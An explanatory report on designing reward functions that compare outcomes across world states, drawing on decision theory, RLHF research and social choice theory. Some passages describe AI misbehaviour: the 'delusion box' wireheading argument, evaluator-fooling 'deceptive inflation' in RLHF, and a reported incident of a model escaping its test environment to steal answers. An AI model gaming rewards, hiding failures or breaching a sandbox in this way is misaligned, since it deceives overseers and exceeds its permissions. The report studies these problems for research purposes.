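# Specifying AI reward functions that compare outcomes across different world states

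## Actions, world states and the numbers that score them

A reward function or utility function is a rule that gives a number to what an AI system does or brings about, with higher numbers for better results. A planning system can use one to pick the action with the highest score, and a training process can use one to adjust a system until its behaviour earns higher scores. The score usually depends on facts that the system does not control and may not know, such as whether a patient is seriously ill or whether a deleted file has a backup. The same function has to cover many situations, and when the system is unsure which one it is in, it has to weigh scores for one situation against scores for another. Setting those comparisons deliberately, and finding out what they are in an existing function, draws on decision theory (the study of reasoned choice), social choice theory (the study of how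 to combine many people's preferences) and machine learning.

### The payoff table

Much of the vocabulary comes from the statistician Leonard Savage. In *The Foundations of Statistics*, Savage (1972) defined a state of the world as a description "leaving no relevant aspect undescribed", a consequence as anything that may happen to the person choosing, and an act as a function that attaches a consequence to each state. In his example, a cook making an omelette has five good eggs in a bowl and must decide what to do with a sixth, which may be rotten. The cook can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away. Breaking it into the bowl produces a six-egg omelette if the egg is good and ruins the other five if it is rotten. Using the saucer protects the five good eggs in either state but leaves a saucer to wash.

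A *world state* is a full description of how things are, apart from the action being chosen. Only one world state is true, but the chooser may not know which. An outcome is the result of taking one action in one world state, and a *payoff table* assigns a number, u(a, s), to each pair of action a and world state s.

Savage was flexible about how finely to divide the states. If the cook does not know whether one rotten egg spoils an omelette, the two states "good egg" and "rotten egg" become four, because each splits according to whether a rotten egg would spoil the omelette. A coarse state stands for a set of finer ones. If each egg in a dozen is either good or rotten, "the brown egg is rotten" covers 2,048 states. Real tables are always coarse in this sense, so a single number in one cell covers cases that a finer table would score separately.

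An AI health assistant hears a person's symptoms and can advise either "hospital" or "rest". The illness is either serious or harmless.

| | Illness is serious | Illness is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Advise hospital | 0 | −5 |
| Advise rest | −100 | 0 |

The best available advice scores 0 in each column. A needless trip to hospital costs 5, and a serious illness left untreated costs 100.

If the assistant knew the state, it could choose the action with the higher payoff in that state's column. Because it doesn't, it needs a way to combine the columns. The standard way is to calculate each action's *expected utility* by multiplying its payoff in each state by the probability of that state and adding the results.

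EU(a) = Σ P(s) · u(a, s), summing over the world states s

Suppose the symptoms put the probability of serious illness at 0.04. Then:

- EU(hospital) = 0.04 × 0 + 0.96 × (−5) = −4.8
- EU(rest) = 0.04 × (−100) + 0.96 × 0 = −4

Rest scores 0.8 higher. The two options tie when 5(1 − p) = 100p, so the break-even probability is 5/105, or about 4.8%. Above that probability, the assistant should advise going to hospital.

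Medical decision researchers worked out the same arithmetic decades ago, though it is not widely used in clinical practice. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) restates the classic version, due to Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer. Let B be the benefit of treating a patient who has the disease, compared with not treating, and H the harm of treating one who does not. Treatment is worthwhile when the probability of disease is above 1/(1 + B/H). With B = 100 and H = 5 this is 1/21, the same 4.8%. The table's four payoffs affect the decision only through the ratio of two differences, one per column, which here is 20 to 1. When the doctor can also order a test, there are two thresholds, one for when to start testing and one for when to skip the test and treat, which Pauker and Kassirer (1980) derived in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*.

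The model assumes that probabilities and utilities are independent. Djulbegovic and colleagues warn that this assumption fails when doctors define the disease by the event that treatment is meant to prevent, because the calculation then counts the same harm twice. For the health assistant, "serious" therefore has to describe the illness as it stands before the advice, not whether the patient later came to harm.

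### Policies, trajectories and returns

The health assistant makes one choice, but most AI systems trained by reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that uses rewards, make many in a row. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) describes an environment whose world state changes from step to step, partly in response to the system's actions. At each step, the system receives an observation, which may be noisy or partial, and chooses its next action. In the simplest model, the Markov decision process, the observation reveals the state completely.

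A *policy* is a rule for which action to take, or with what probability, in each state. Following a policy produces a *trajectory*, a sequence of states and actions. The reward function gives a number to each step, usually written r(s, a, s′) for the state, the action and the next state, and the *return* is the sum of these numbers along the trajectory. Later rewards usually count for less, through a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

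G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

In Murphy's example with γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is discounted to 0.86 for a system that needs 15 steps to reach it and to 0.84 for one that needs 17.

Training aims to find the policy with the highest expected return, which Murphy calls an instance of maximising expected utility. The trajectory replaces the outcome, and its return replaces the payoff. Savage's approach already allowed for this because it treated the choice of a whole plan as a single decision. A policy is one row of a larger table, just like the plan "Break the egg into the bowl, and in case of disaster have toast". The health assistant is the one-step case, where the return is just the payoff u(a, s).

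The word "state" does double duty here. The columns of a payoff table are alternatives, of which only one is true, while the states of a trajectory follow one another and all of them happen. Numbers from different states end up in the same sum either way. A policy that gives up 3 units of reward in one state to gain 4 in a later one is making a trade between states even when nothing is uncertain. (Whether adding up step rewards is a sound way to score a trajectory at all is a further assumption with axioms of its own.)

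### Ordinal and cardinal scales

So far we have treated the payoffs as numbers we can multiply and add, but not every set of numbers allows this. An *ordinal* scale gives only an order. The finishing places in a race are ordinal because they show who came first, second and third, but not whether the gaps were a second or an hour. A *cardinal* scale also gives the relative size of the gaps. Temperature in Celsius is cardinal because the rise from 10 to 20 degrees equals the rise from 20 to 30. The zero point and the size of a degree are still conventions, and Fahrenheit uses different ones.

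Expected utility needs cardinal numbers, and an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) shows why. An even chance of 2 or 4 averages 3, and an even chance of 0 or 5 averages 2.5, so the first gamble looks better. But if the numbers are only ordinal, we can replace the 5 with a 10, because the four outcomes stay in the same order. The second gamble then averages 5 and looks better than the first.

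The usual way to obtain cardinal numbers is to ask about lotteries, an idea that goes back to the philosopher Frank Ramsey in 1926. For example, a person might prefer Cardiff to Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam, as a holiday destination. An interviewer offers them a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and varies the odds until they are indifferent. If that happens when the chance of Cardiff is three-quarters, Bangkok scores 0.75 on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1.

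In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out when this procedure is legitimate. Their theorem concerns a person who ranks lotteries, and it has four conditions:

- The person can compare any two lotteries.
- The rankings never run in a circle.
- For any three options in order of preference, some mixture of the worst and the best is exactly as good as the middle one (continuity).
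- Mixing the same third option, in the same proportion, into two lotteries does not reverse the preference between them (independence).

If and only if all four hold, there is a utility function on outcomes such that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility.

Under the theorem's uniqueness clause, any other function that represents the same preferences in this way has the form a·u + b, with a positive. Only the zero and the unit can change, as between Celsius and Fahrenheit. The holiday scale of 0, ¾ and 1 could equally be 1, 4 and 5, but once Amsterdam and Cardiff have their numbers, Bangkok's is fixed. The same a and b must apply in every world state.

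The independence condition has well-known critics. In the early 1950s the French economist Maurice Allais described a pair of choices that can be laid out as a draw from a hundred numbered tickets. In the first choice, one option pays $2,400 on every ticket. The other pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,500 on tickets 2 to 34 and $2,400 on the rest. Many people take the sure $2,400. In the second choice, both options pay nothing on tickets 35 to 100, with the other payouts unchanged, and many of these people switch to the option that could pay $2,500. No utility function can represent both preferences, because the only change was to tickets on which the two options paid the same. Expected utility scores each state separately and adds the scores, so what happens on ticket 50 cannot affect how much an extra $100 on ticket 20 is worth. Some decision theorists regard the common pattern as a mistake,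 and others see it as a reason to doubt the theory.

### Comparing one state with another

Two kinds of judgement across states recur in this report. A *level comparison* ranks an outcome in one state against an outcome in another, such as "getting soaked on a wet day is worse than carrying an umbrella for nothing on a dry one." A *difference comparison* weighs an improvement in one state against an improvement in another, such as "having the umbrella on a wet day is worth ten times as much as being free of it on a dry day." For a given chance of rain, the difference comparison determines whether to take the umbrella.

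The health assistant's table contains both kinds of comparison. It puts an untreated serious illness (−100) below a needless hospital trip (−5), and it makes the right advice worth 20 times as much in the serious state as in the harmless one. Its two zeros also put a seriously ill patient in hospital on a par with a healthy one resting at home, a level comparison that nobody would defend. Taking 50 off both payoffs in the serious column would be more realistic but wouldn't change the advice. The expected utilities would become −6.8 for hospital and −6 for rest, so rest would still lead by 0.8.

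Doubling the payoffs in the serious column does change what the assistant should recommend. Hospital still scores 0 there, and rest now scores −200. Hospital is still the better advice when the illness is serious, and rest when it is harmless. But the expected utility of rest falls to −8 while that of hospital stays at −4.8, so the assistant should now send the same patient, with a 4% risk, to hospital. The break-even probability drops to 5/205, about 2.4%.

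A tester who tried both versions of the assistant only on patients with a known diagnosis would find no difference between them. They differ only when the diagnosis is uncertain, which is the situation the assistant is meant for. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem doesn't determine which table to use either. Doubling all four payoffs would only change the unit, but doubling one column describes a person with different preferences. Under the original table, a needless hospital trip is exactly as bad as a 5% chance of an untreated serious illness (with a harmless illness and rest at home otherwise). Under the new one, the trip is clearly better than that risk. The theorem can be used to express such preferences as numbers, but someone must first decide how much a mistake in one state matters relative to a mistake in the other. Better medical data would make the 0.04 more precise but wouldn't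 change the 20-to-1 ratio.

Designers of medical AI do decide it, some more openly than others. Triage systems sort patients by urgency, and they can under-triage (treat an emergency as routine) or over-triage (the reverse). *CRS-Triage* (2026) penalises under-triage three times as heavily as over-triage, a ratio its designers chose as a practical compromise after trying several. Raising the ratio consistently reduced under-triage and increased over-triage. With equal penalties, the system's overall classification score improved slightly, but its under-triage rate on one set of emergency-department records rose above the full system's 9.6%. In a two-state table like the health assistant's, a ratio of 3 would put the break-even probability at 25%. At a 4% risk, the assistant would advise going to hospital only if the ratio exceeded 24.

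Sometimes the ratio is implicit in the formula. *LLM-Guided Evolution for Medical Decision Pipelines* (2026) scores candidate programs by 0.85 × accuracy + 0.15 × the share of emergencies they catch. The stated reason is that missing an emergency is much riskier than sending a non-urgent patient to hospital. Under this formula, correctly labelling one more emergency is worth 1 + 0.15/(0.85q) times as much as correctly labelling one more non-emergency, where q is the proportion of emergencies among the test cases. The ratio is about 1.4 if half the cases are emergencies and about 2.8 if a tenth are. Whoever assembles the test set therefore changes the difference comparison, quite possibly without knowing it.

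A language model that gives medical advice may have no stated ratio for weighing missed emergencies against unnecessary referrals. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026) inferred the priorities implicit in models' triage choices and judged them against a 5-to-1 ratio. On its expanded set of cases, OpenAI's small model GPT-5-mini caught 42% of emergencies while referring only 8% of non-emergencies, which amounts to a strong preference for sparing hospitals over protecting patients. The study attributes much of a deployed triage tool's unsafe default behaviour to the lack of an explicit priority between the two errors. When the researchers stated the priority in plain language, capable models shifted their advice towards it.

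## Scoring observations, world states or whole histories

The health assistant's table has a number for every action in every world state, even though the assistant cannot see which state it is in. Many reward functions use less information than this, and some use more. Reward functions fall into three kinds, depending on whether they score observations, world states or whole histories.

| Kind of function | What it scores | What it has to score equally |
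|---|---|---|
| Observation-based | What the system's sensors or inputs deliver | World states that produce the same observation |
| State-based | The world state at one moment | Different routes to the same state |
| History-based | The whole trajectory of states and actions | Nothing, if the description is full enough |

Each forced equality in the last column is a level comparison, and the designer makes it by choosing the input, before picking any numbers. (The usual sum of step rewards is a restricted kind of history-based function.)

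### What a camera image leaves out

A home-care robot's camera shows a man lying still on a sofa. He may be asleep or unconscious, but a reward function that sees only the image has to give both states the same score. The designer could use an average. If sleep scores 0, unconsciousness scores −100 and 2% of such images show an unconscious man, the image scores −2. That score is right only while the rate stays at 2%. If the robot stops bringing the man his medicine and the rate rises to 10%, the image should score −10, but the function still gives it −2.

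A longer run of images would help, because a sleeping man eventually gets up, but not if the system can tamper with its own inputs. In 2011 the computer scientists Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau described a "delusion box", a device that lets a system replace its observations with any others. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, restates their argument for a system that receives a reward between 0 and 1 as part of each observation. With the box, the system can show itself a reward of 1 at every step. Without using it, the system averages a lower reward r. If p is the system's probability that the box exists, using the box has an expected reward of at least p, and ignoring it has an expected reward of at most pr + (1 − p). So using the box is better whenever p is above 1/(2 − r), which is about 83% for r = 0.8. The system can bring p as close to 1 as necessary by exploring its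 environment.

### Scoring a learned model of the world

Hibbard's remedy is to score the world state as the system infers it. His dogs are out of sight as he writes, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen and judges them reasonably happy. His judgement depends on a mental model that he built from observations, and a misleading observation would do nothing for the dogs. A *model-based utility function* works in the same way, in two steps. The system first finds the most probable model q of its environment, given its history h of actions and observations. It then averages utility over the internal histories z that the model might have gone through:

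u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) · u_q(h, z), summing over the possible z

This is an expected utility over the model's internal histories rather than over world states. In one of Hibbard's two worked examples, a yes-or-no variable takes a new random value every fourth step, and the system scores 1 each time it predicts the next value correctly. If it watches the variable, it is right on three of every four steps and has a 50% chance of being right on the other, so it averages 0.875. If it overwrites its own observations, it has to guess every time and averages 0.5, so it chooses not to overwrite them.

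Two small examples do not prove that such systems avoid self-delusion in general. Hibbard notes an exception in environments with no randomness, where a system that has learned an accurate model no longer needs to observe anything.

The designer also faces a harder problem, which is having to write the utility function before the system has learned its model. In chess the designer can supply the model too, but nobody can do that for the physical world. Hibbard's example of a utility function is "1 when John Smith is healthy, and 0 otherwise". A program then has to find the parts of the learned model that correspond to John Smith and to his health. There may be no match, or several, and the match may change as the system learns more. Hibbard expects designers to know enough about the world to write specifications that match the intended parts of the model.

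Even a successful match can leave some comparisons unspecified. Suppose an early model has a single variable for health, and a later one splits it into freedom from pain and life expectancy. The designer never ranked a long life in pain against a short one without it. That level comparison will depend on how the matching program handles the two new variables, even though the text of the utility function hasn't changed.

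### Two routes to the same state

An AI purchasing agent promises a seller not to buy elsewhere before noon. In one trajectory, the agent waits, the seller withdraws at noon, and the agent buys from a rival. In another, the agent buys from the rival at eleven, and the seller, who would have withdrawn at noon regardless, never finds out. In both cases, the same goods are in the same warehouse by evening, bought at the same price. A reward function that depends only on the evening's state must give both trajectories the same score, although the agent broke its promise in the second.

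A reader's comment on *Utility versus Reward function*, a 2018 post by the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong, describes a more serious case. World w2 is better than world w1, but getting there means killing everyone and replacing them with different, happier people. A system that ranks the two worlds only as end states will always favour moving to w2.

One fix is to record past events in the state, for example by adding a variable for whether the agent has broken a promise. A state-based reward function can then score whatever is recorded, but someone has to decide what to record.

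Armstrong's post takes this repair to its limit. It asks whether the reward functions of reinforcement learning and the utility functions of decision theory are really the same thing. His reward function gives a number after each action and observation, based on the record so far. His utility function gives one number to a whole world, and each world includes the system's full record of observations. If the system will take only a fixed number of steps, each kind can be converted into the other. To get a utility function from rewards, add up the rewards in each world's record. To get rewards from a utility function U, choose any reference policy π₀ and reward each step by how much it changes expected utility, supposing that the system followed π₀ from then on:

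R(hₜ) = E[U | hₜ, π₀] − E[U | hₜ₋₁, π₀]

When these rewards are added up, the intermediate terms cancel, leaving the expected utility at the end minus a constant that no later action can affect. A system maximising the sum of the rewards therefore chooses the same policies as one maximising U.

With this conversion, the score for the man on the sofa can fall from −2 to −10 when the home-care robot skips the medicine, because the record includes the robot's actions as well as its images. But the designer needs the right probabilities to calculate that score, and Armstrong's result holds only for a system that calculates those probabilities exactly.

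With no last step, the equivalence is only partial. Every bounded reward function with discounting still has a matching bounded utility function, but converting a utility function into rewards can fail. Suppose utility is 1 if the system chooses action A forever and 0 if it ever chooses B. If the reference policy always chooses B, expected utility under that policy is 0 after every history, so every reward is 0. The rewards then give the system no reason to prefer A, even though choosing A forever would yield a utility of 1. In other cases the conversion works but the rewards grow without limit. Armstrong recommends utility functions when the designer knows which outcomes are ideal, and reward functions when the designer knows which local moves are best.

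### What coherence theorems leave open

The choice between states and histories is also central to a long-running argument about AI risk. It starts from *coherence theorems*, such as von Neumann and Morgenstern's, which derive a utility function from consistency conditions on preferences. Spelled out, it has three premises and two intermediate conclusions:

1. A system with inconsistent preferences will sometimes lose out by its own standards.
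2. A highly capable system will not go on losing out in this way.
3. So a highly capable system will act as if it maximises expected utility.
4. So it will be goal-directed, meaning that it steers the world towards particular outcomes.
5. Highly capable systems that steer towards outcomes we don't want are dangerous.

People usually support the first premise with an example about trades. A collector will pay €1 to swap painting A for B, €1 to swap B for C and €1 to swap C for A. After three swaps, the collector has the original painting back and is €3 poorer.

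Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, argued that maximising expected utility does not make a system goal-directed. The LessWrong reply *comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed* summarises his reasoning: any behaviour maximises some utility function, but not all behaviour is goal-directed. For any policy, such a function can score 1 for each step on which the system does what the policy prescribes and 0 for any other step. A robot that only twitches, for example, gets a perfect score from a function that rewards twitching.

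A function like this scores histories. The theorems apply to any set of outcomes, whether states or histories. The collector's preferences run in a circle if the outcomes are paintings owned at the end of the day, but if they are histories, the collector may enjoy swapping paintings and think €3 a fair price. The people who switch in Allais's ticket example can also be consistent, if "nothing, after turning down a certain $2,400" is a different outcome from "nothing, after turning down a gamble". Counting only states as outcomes doesn't necessarily make the collector inconsistent, because if the state includes the date, the collector can consistently prefer B on Monday, C on Tuesday and A on Wednesday. The theorems constrain behaviour much more when the states are coarse enough to leave such details out.

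Defenders of the argument reply that useful goals are mostly about states. People want code that runs and patients who recover, and developers train systems by grading results. A system that wasted effort repeatedly returning to the same states would get poor grades, so training should produce systems that act as if they rank outcomes. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* makes a similar argument against Shah.

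A recent incident also counts in their favour. *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (Willison, 2026) describes an unreleased OpenAI model that was taking a cybersecurity test with its guardrails off. The model broke out of its test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers.

This reply replaces the theorem with a claim about how developers train AI systems. The claim is plausible, and the incident fits it, but it needs separate evidence and could become less true if developers changed what they grade. People also care about how results are obtained. OpenAI treated the theft as a security incident, even though a stolen answer can look identical to one that was worked out. A developer who wants to penalise the break-in has to score how the system got the answer as well as the answer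 itself.

### When evaluators see only part of what happened

Developers often learn a reward function from people's judgements. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), evaluators compare pairs of behaviours, and developers fit a reward function to the evaluators' choices and use it to train the system. Even if the developers mean to score whole histories, the evaluators can judge only what they see.

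In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analysed RLHF with evaluators who see only part of what happens. In their model, a single evaluator with fixed standards sees some observations, forms a belief about the trajectory behind them and tends to choose the behaviour with the higher expected return under that belief. Standard RLHF treats these choices as if the evaluator had seen everything, so it learns the *apparent return*, which is the true return averaged over the trajectories the evaluator thinks might have occurred.

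In one example, an AI assistant has to install two pieces of software, and the evaluator sees only a log. The assistant can run the second installation with error messages suppressed. If the log doesn't mention the second program, the evaluator thinks the assistant either skipped it or hid a failure. An evaluator who rarely suspects a hidden failure will reward the assistant for suppressing errors. In another example, a successful installation leaves no trace in the log unless the assistant turns on detailed logging, which produces pages of text that the evaluator would rather not read. An evaluator who is too suspicious, and assumes the assistant skipped any installation missing from the log, will reward it for turning on detailed logging.

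Lang and colleagues call the first failure *deceptive inflation*, in which the policy makes the evaluator overestimate it more and its apparent return rises. They call the second *overjustification*, in which the policy gives up some true return to make the evaluator underestimate it less. A doctoral student overjustifies by spending a whole weekly meeting documenting last week's work, leaving no time to plan the next steps.

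They also proved that at least one of the two must occur whenever RLHF goes wrong in this way. Let E⁺ be the average amount by which the evaluator overestimates a policy's return, and E⁻ the average amount by which the evaluator underestimates it. Then:

apparent return − true return = E⁺ − E⁻

A policy that only looks best has a higher apparent return and a lower true return than the policy that is truly best, so its E⁺ − E⁻ must be larger. Either its E⁺ is higher, which is deceptive inflation, or its E⁻ is lower, which is overjustification. The theorem assumes that each state always produces the same observation.

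If the developers knew exactly what the evaluator believed, they could correct for it, but the feedback might still leave some comparisons undetermined. In the software example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed errors. The feedback reveals only the average value of the two cases, weighted by the evaluator's belief. If the evaluator thinks they are equally likely, a return of 6 for each case leads to the same choices by the evaluator as a return of 0 without suppression and 12 with it. No amount of this kind of feedback can show how the two cases compare in value. In general, two return functions fit the same feedback if they differ only by a constant and a function that averages to zero under the evaluator's belief for every possible observation.

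Lang and colleagues tried the correction in four small simulations where standard RLHF had learned the wrong policy. It produced the best policy in three, but they attributed one of those successes to luck because the feedback had left the return function ambiguous.

Nobody has a full list of an evaluator's beliefs about every possible sequence of states. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) therefore models beliefs about a smaller set of features, such as whether a robot hand is holding a ball. In an early RLHF experiment, the hand sometimes hovered between the camera and the ball, and evaluators approved because they thought it had grasped the ball. A developer who knew about this mistake could interpret the approval as a reward for grasping, not hovering. Such feedback is no longer ambiguous if the evaluator's beliefs are varied enough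 to distinguish every combination of features that can occur. Lang and Forré suggest using large pretrained models to approximate those beliefs, but their paper is theoretical and does not test the idea.

*RLHS* (2025) addresses consequences that come after the conversation. An evaluator who sees a whole exchange may still misjudge it, because the effects of the AI's advice depend on what the user does next. The paper proposes simulating those effects before collecting feedback, so that the evaluator has the benefit of hindsight.

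More recent work tries to include the full trajectory in the score. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, train a second model to read everything an agent did and report any deception, while a separate verifier checks the reports and penalises the agent for those it confirms. The method reduced deception in role-playing, search and online shopping tasks, even when the monitoring model was weaker than the agent. Its theoretical guarantee holds only if the penalties outweigh the agent's gains from deception and the verifier is accurate enough that a correct report scores higher than a false one.

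## Which comparisons across states a decision rule needs

After designers decide what to score, they need a *decision rule*, which ranks actions by their rows in the payoff table. Expected utility is the standard rule, but it needs probabilities, and several other rules don't. The rules also differ in how much of the table they use. We can find out what a rule uses by changing the table and checking whether the ranking of actions ever changes. If adding 200 to every payoff in one state never changes the ranking, the rule does not depend on whether that state's payoffs are higher or lower than another's.

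We can use the health assistant's table as the test. The hospital option scores 0 if the illness is serious and −5 if it is harmless. Resting scores −100 if the illness is serious and 0 if it is harmless.

### Rules that stay within a column

One action *dominates* another if it is at least as good in every world state and better in at least one. Checking for dominance requires only the order of the payoffs within each state. A designer could replace the serious column's 0 and −100 with 3 and 2, and the harmless column's −5 and 0 with −1,000 and 7, without changing which actions dominate. But often neither action dominates the other. Here, the hospital is better in the serious state and rest is better in the harmless one. The rule would only exclude an option like a second hospital two hours further away, which is worse than the near one in both states.

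Another way to avoid comparing outcomes across states is to pick the most probable state and take the best action for it. At a 4% risk of serious illness, the assistant would advise rest, even if an untreated serious illness scored minus a million. This rule can rank any set of actions, but it ignores their outcomes in every state except the most probable one.

### Maximin

*Maximin* ranks actions by their worst payoff. Puppe and Schlag (2006), in *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent*, credit it to the statistician Abraham Wald. The worst payoff is −5 for hospital and −100 for rest, so maximin ranks hospital higher.

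Maximin finds the worst payoff in each row by comparing payoffs in different states. These are level comparisons, and maximin needs no other kind, so its ranking stays the same under any change that preserves the order of all the payoffs in the table, both within and across columns.

Adding 200 to both payoffs in the serious state gives 200 for hospital and 100 for rest. Hospital's worst payoff is still −5, but rest's is now 0, so the maximin choice changes from hospital to rest. The right advice is still better than the wrong advice by 100 in the serious state and by 5 in the harmless one.

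### Minimax regret and expected utility

The *regret* of an action in a state is the best payoff available there minus the action's own payoff. *Minimax regret*, which Savage proposed, selects the action whose largest regret is smallest. Hospital's regrets are 0 and 5, and rest's are 100 and 0, so the rule selects hospital. A state shift b(s) raises the best payoff and the action's payoff by the same amount, so it doesn't change any regret. But the rule still needs a difference comparison, because it compares a regret of 100 in one state with a regret of 5 in the other. Dividing the serious column by 50 would reduce rest's largest regret to 2, and the rule would then select rest.

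Regret also depends on which other actions are available. Suppose the assistant could tell the patient to leave on a long-awaited holiday, which scores 110 if the illness is harmless and −300 if it is serious. Adding this option raises the regrets in the harmless state to 115 for hospital and 110 for rest. Rest now ranks above hospital, although the holiday itself ranks last.

Expected utility ignores state shifts too. Write EU′ for expected utility after adding b(s) to every payoff in each state s:

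EU′(a) = Σ P(s) · [u(a, s) + b(s)] = EU(a) + Σ P(s) · b(s)

EU′(a) − EU′(a′) = EU(a) − EU(a′), because the last sum is the same for every action

So adding 200 to the serious column leaves rest 0.8 ahead of hospital, as before. A state scale k(s), such as doubling the serious column, does not cancel in this way. The ranking is safe in general only if every state has the same factor. (Potential shaping in reinforcement learning relies on a similar cancellation, as does adding a constant to the score of every response to one prompt when training a language model.)

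A chooser without probabilities can give every state the same weight, a rule traditionally called the *principle of insufficient reason*. The proof also covers this rule. It does not cover economist Leonid Hurwicz's compromise rule, which gives weight α to an action's best payoff and 1 − α to its worst. Hurwicz's rule requires comparing both payoff levels and payoff differences across states.

| Rule | Changes that never alter its ranking | Comparisons across states it needs | Advice | Advice after adding 200 to the serious state |
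|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance | Any order-preserving change, different for each state | None | No verdict | No verdict |
| Most probable state | Any order-preserving change, different for each state | None | Rest | Rest |
| Maximin | Any order-preserving change, the same for every state | Levels | Hospital | Rest |
| Minimax regret | A different shift for each state, one scale for all | Differences | Hospital | Hospital |
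| Equal weights | A different shift for each state, one scale for all | Differences | Hospital | Hospital |
| Expected utility (4% risk) | A different shift for each state, one scale for all | Differences | Rest | Rest |
| Hurwicz (α between 0 and 1) | One shift and one scale for all states | Levels and differences | Hospital | Hospital if α is above 1/21 |

The 1/21 in the last row is the break-even probability from the original table. After the change, each action has its best payoff in the serious state and its worst in the harmless state, so α weights the payoffs as the probability of serious illness would.

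Minimax regret requires knowing only which of two utility differences is larger, while expected utility usually requires knowing how many times larger. Roberts (2006), in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, gives an example with three people that carries over to three equally probable states. Action x beats y in one state by more than y beats x in either of the others. This doesn't determine which action has the higher total, because the two smaller losses together may or may not outweigh the gain. A third action can sometimes settle the question. If it beats y in one of the two losing states by exactly the amount x loses in the other, then it beats x in that first state by the sum of the two losses, and we can compare that difference with the gain.

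### When the action changes the state

The proof used the same probabilities for every action. Now suppose the assistant can recommend a preventive treatment that lowers the score by 1 and cuts the chance of serious illness from 0.04 to 0.02. Whichever illness develops, a doctor will diagnose it before anyone chooses between hospital and rest. The patient then gets the right care, which scores 0 in either state.

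- EU(prevention) = −1 + 0.02 × 0 + 0.98 × 0 = −1
- EU(no prevention) = 0.04 × 0 + 0.96 × 0 = 0

Prevention looks worthless, because the table treats a serious illness in hospital as no worse than a harmless one at home. Putting both payoffs in the serious state 200 lower reverses the result:

- EU(prevention) = −1 + 0.02 × (−200) = −5
- EU(no prevention) = 0.04 × (−200) = −8

The shift no longer cancels because each action now has its own value of Σ P(s) · b(s). Prevention is the better choice whenever serious illness, properly treated, is more than 50 points worse than harmless illness. The choice between hospital and rest doesn't reveal the size of this difference, because no shift changes that choice. Designers could therefore tune a table until its triage advice was excellent, reuse it for preventive care, and get a system that never recommends prevention.

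Strictly speaking, "the illness is serious" is no longer a world state, because it depends on the action. We can instead define each world state by what would happen under each action. We assume that prevention never causes a serious illness.

| | Serious either way (2%) | Serious only without prevention (2%) | Harmless either way (96%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevention | −201 | −1 | −1 |
| No prevention | −200 | −200 | 0 |

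The expected utilities are again −5 and −8, and adding a constant to any of these three columns would not change the ranking. But somebody still has to judge how much worse a treated serious illness is than a harmless one, and that judgement now determines the gap of 199 within the middle column.

### People in place of states

Economists have studied the same problem with people in the columns, policies or social arrangements in the rows, and each person's welfare under each arrangement as the numbers. In 1951 Kenneth Arrow showed that no method of combining individual rankings of three or more options can meet all of the following conditions. The method must produce a complete and consistent ranking whatever people prefer, and it must follow a unanimous preference. Its ranking of any two options must depend only on how people rank those two, and no single person's strict preferences may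 always prevail.

Amartya Sen traced Arrow's impossibility result to missing information. Arrow's framework leaves out both the strength of preferences and any comparison between people. Sen classified assumptions about welfare numbers according to how the numbers can be changed without losing information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* lists the main classes and the rules they permit.

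| Changes that lose no information | What is comparable between people | Rules that can satisfy Arrow's conditions |
|---|---|---|
| An order-preserving change for each person | Nothing | None |
| A shift and a scale for each person | Nothing | None |
| One order-preserving change for everyone | Levels | Maximin |
| A shift for each person, one scale for everyone | Differences | Adding up welfare |
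| One shift and one scale for everyone | Levels and differences | Either |

With states back in the columns, the top two rows give a result about decision rules. Suppose a rule ranks every set of three or more actions, prefers an action that is better in every state, and ranks two actions by their own payoffs alone. If the rule makes no comparisons across states, there must be one state that always decides its ranking, so that whenever one action is better than another in that state, the rule prefers it. The most-probable-state rule is an example, and all the others share its defect.

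If differences in welfare can be compared but levels cannot, the only methods available rank options by a weighted sum of welfare, apart from how they break ties. Roberts reports that the economists Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers proved this in 1977. When the columns are states rather than people, the weights act as probabilities and the rule is expected utility. Minimax regret needs no more information, but it is not one of these methods because a third option, such as the holiday, can change how it ranks the other two.

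If the method must also treat everyone alike, the weights are equal. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (1999), in *Utilitarianism and the Theory of Justice*, give a proof, which we can illustrate with two states that the chooser has no reason to distinguish. Action x yields 3 in the first state and 7 in the second, and y yields 8 and 2. Because the labels of the states don't matter, x is as good as an action that yields 7 and 3. Subtracting 7 from both payoffs in the first state and 2 from both in the second leaves 0 and 1 for x, and 1 and 0 for y, which differ only in their labels. So x and y tie, as do any two actions with the same total. By dominance, an action with a higher total beats one with a lower total.

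Maskin (1979), in *Decision-Making under Ignorance with Implications for Social Choice*, proved results about choice without probabilities by relabelling each state as a person and adapting a theorem of d'Aspremont and Gevers. He assumed that only levels are comparable, so applying the same order-preserving change to every payoff should never alter the choice. He also assumed that the rule ranks actions consistently, respects dominance, ignores the labels of states and ignores any state in which all the actions do equally well. If outcomes come in enough different grades, only *leximin* and *leximax* meet these conditions. Leximin compares the worst payoffs, then the second worst if those tie, and so on. Leximax does the same from the best payoff down. Excluding rules that always go by the best possible outcome leaves leximin. From a slightly different list of conditions, including continuity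 and indifference to duplicate states, Maskin derived ordinary maximin.

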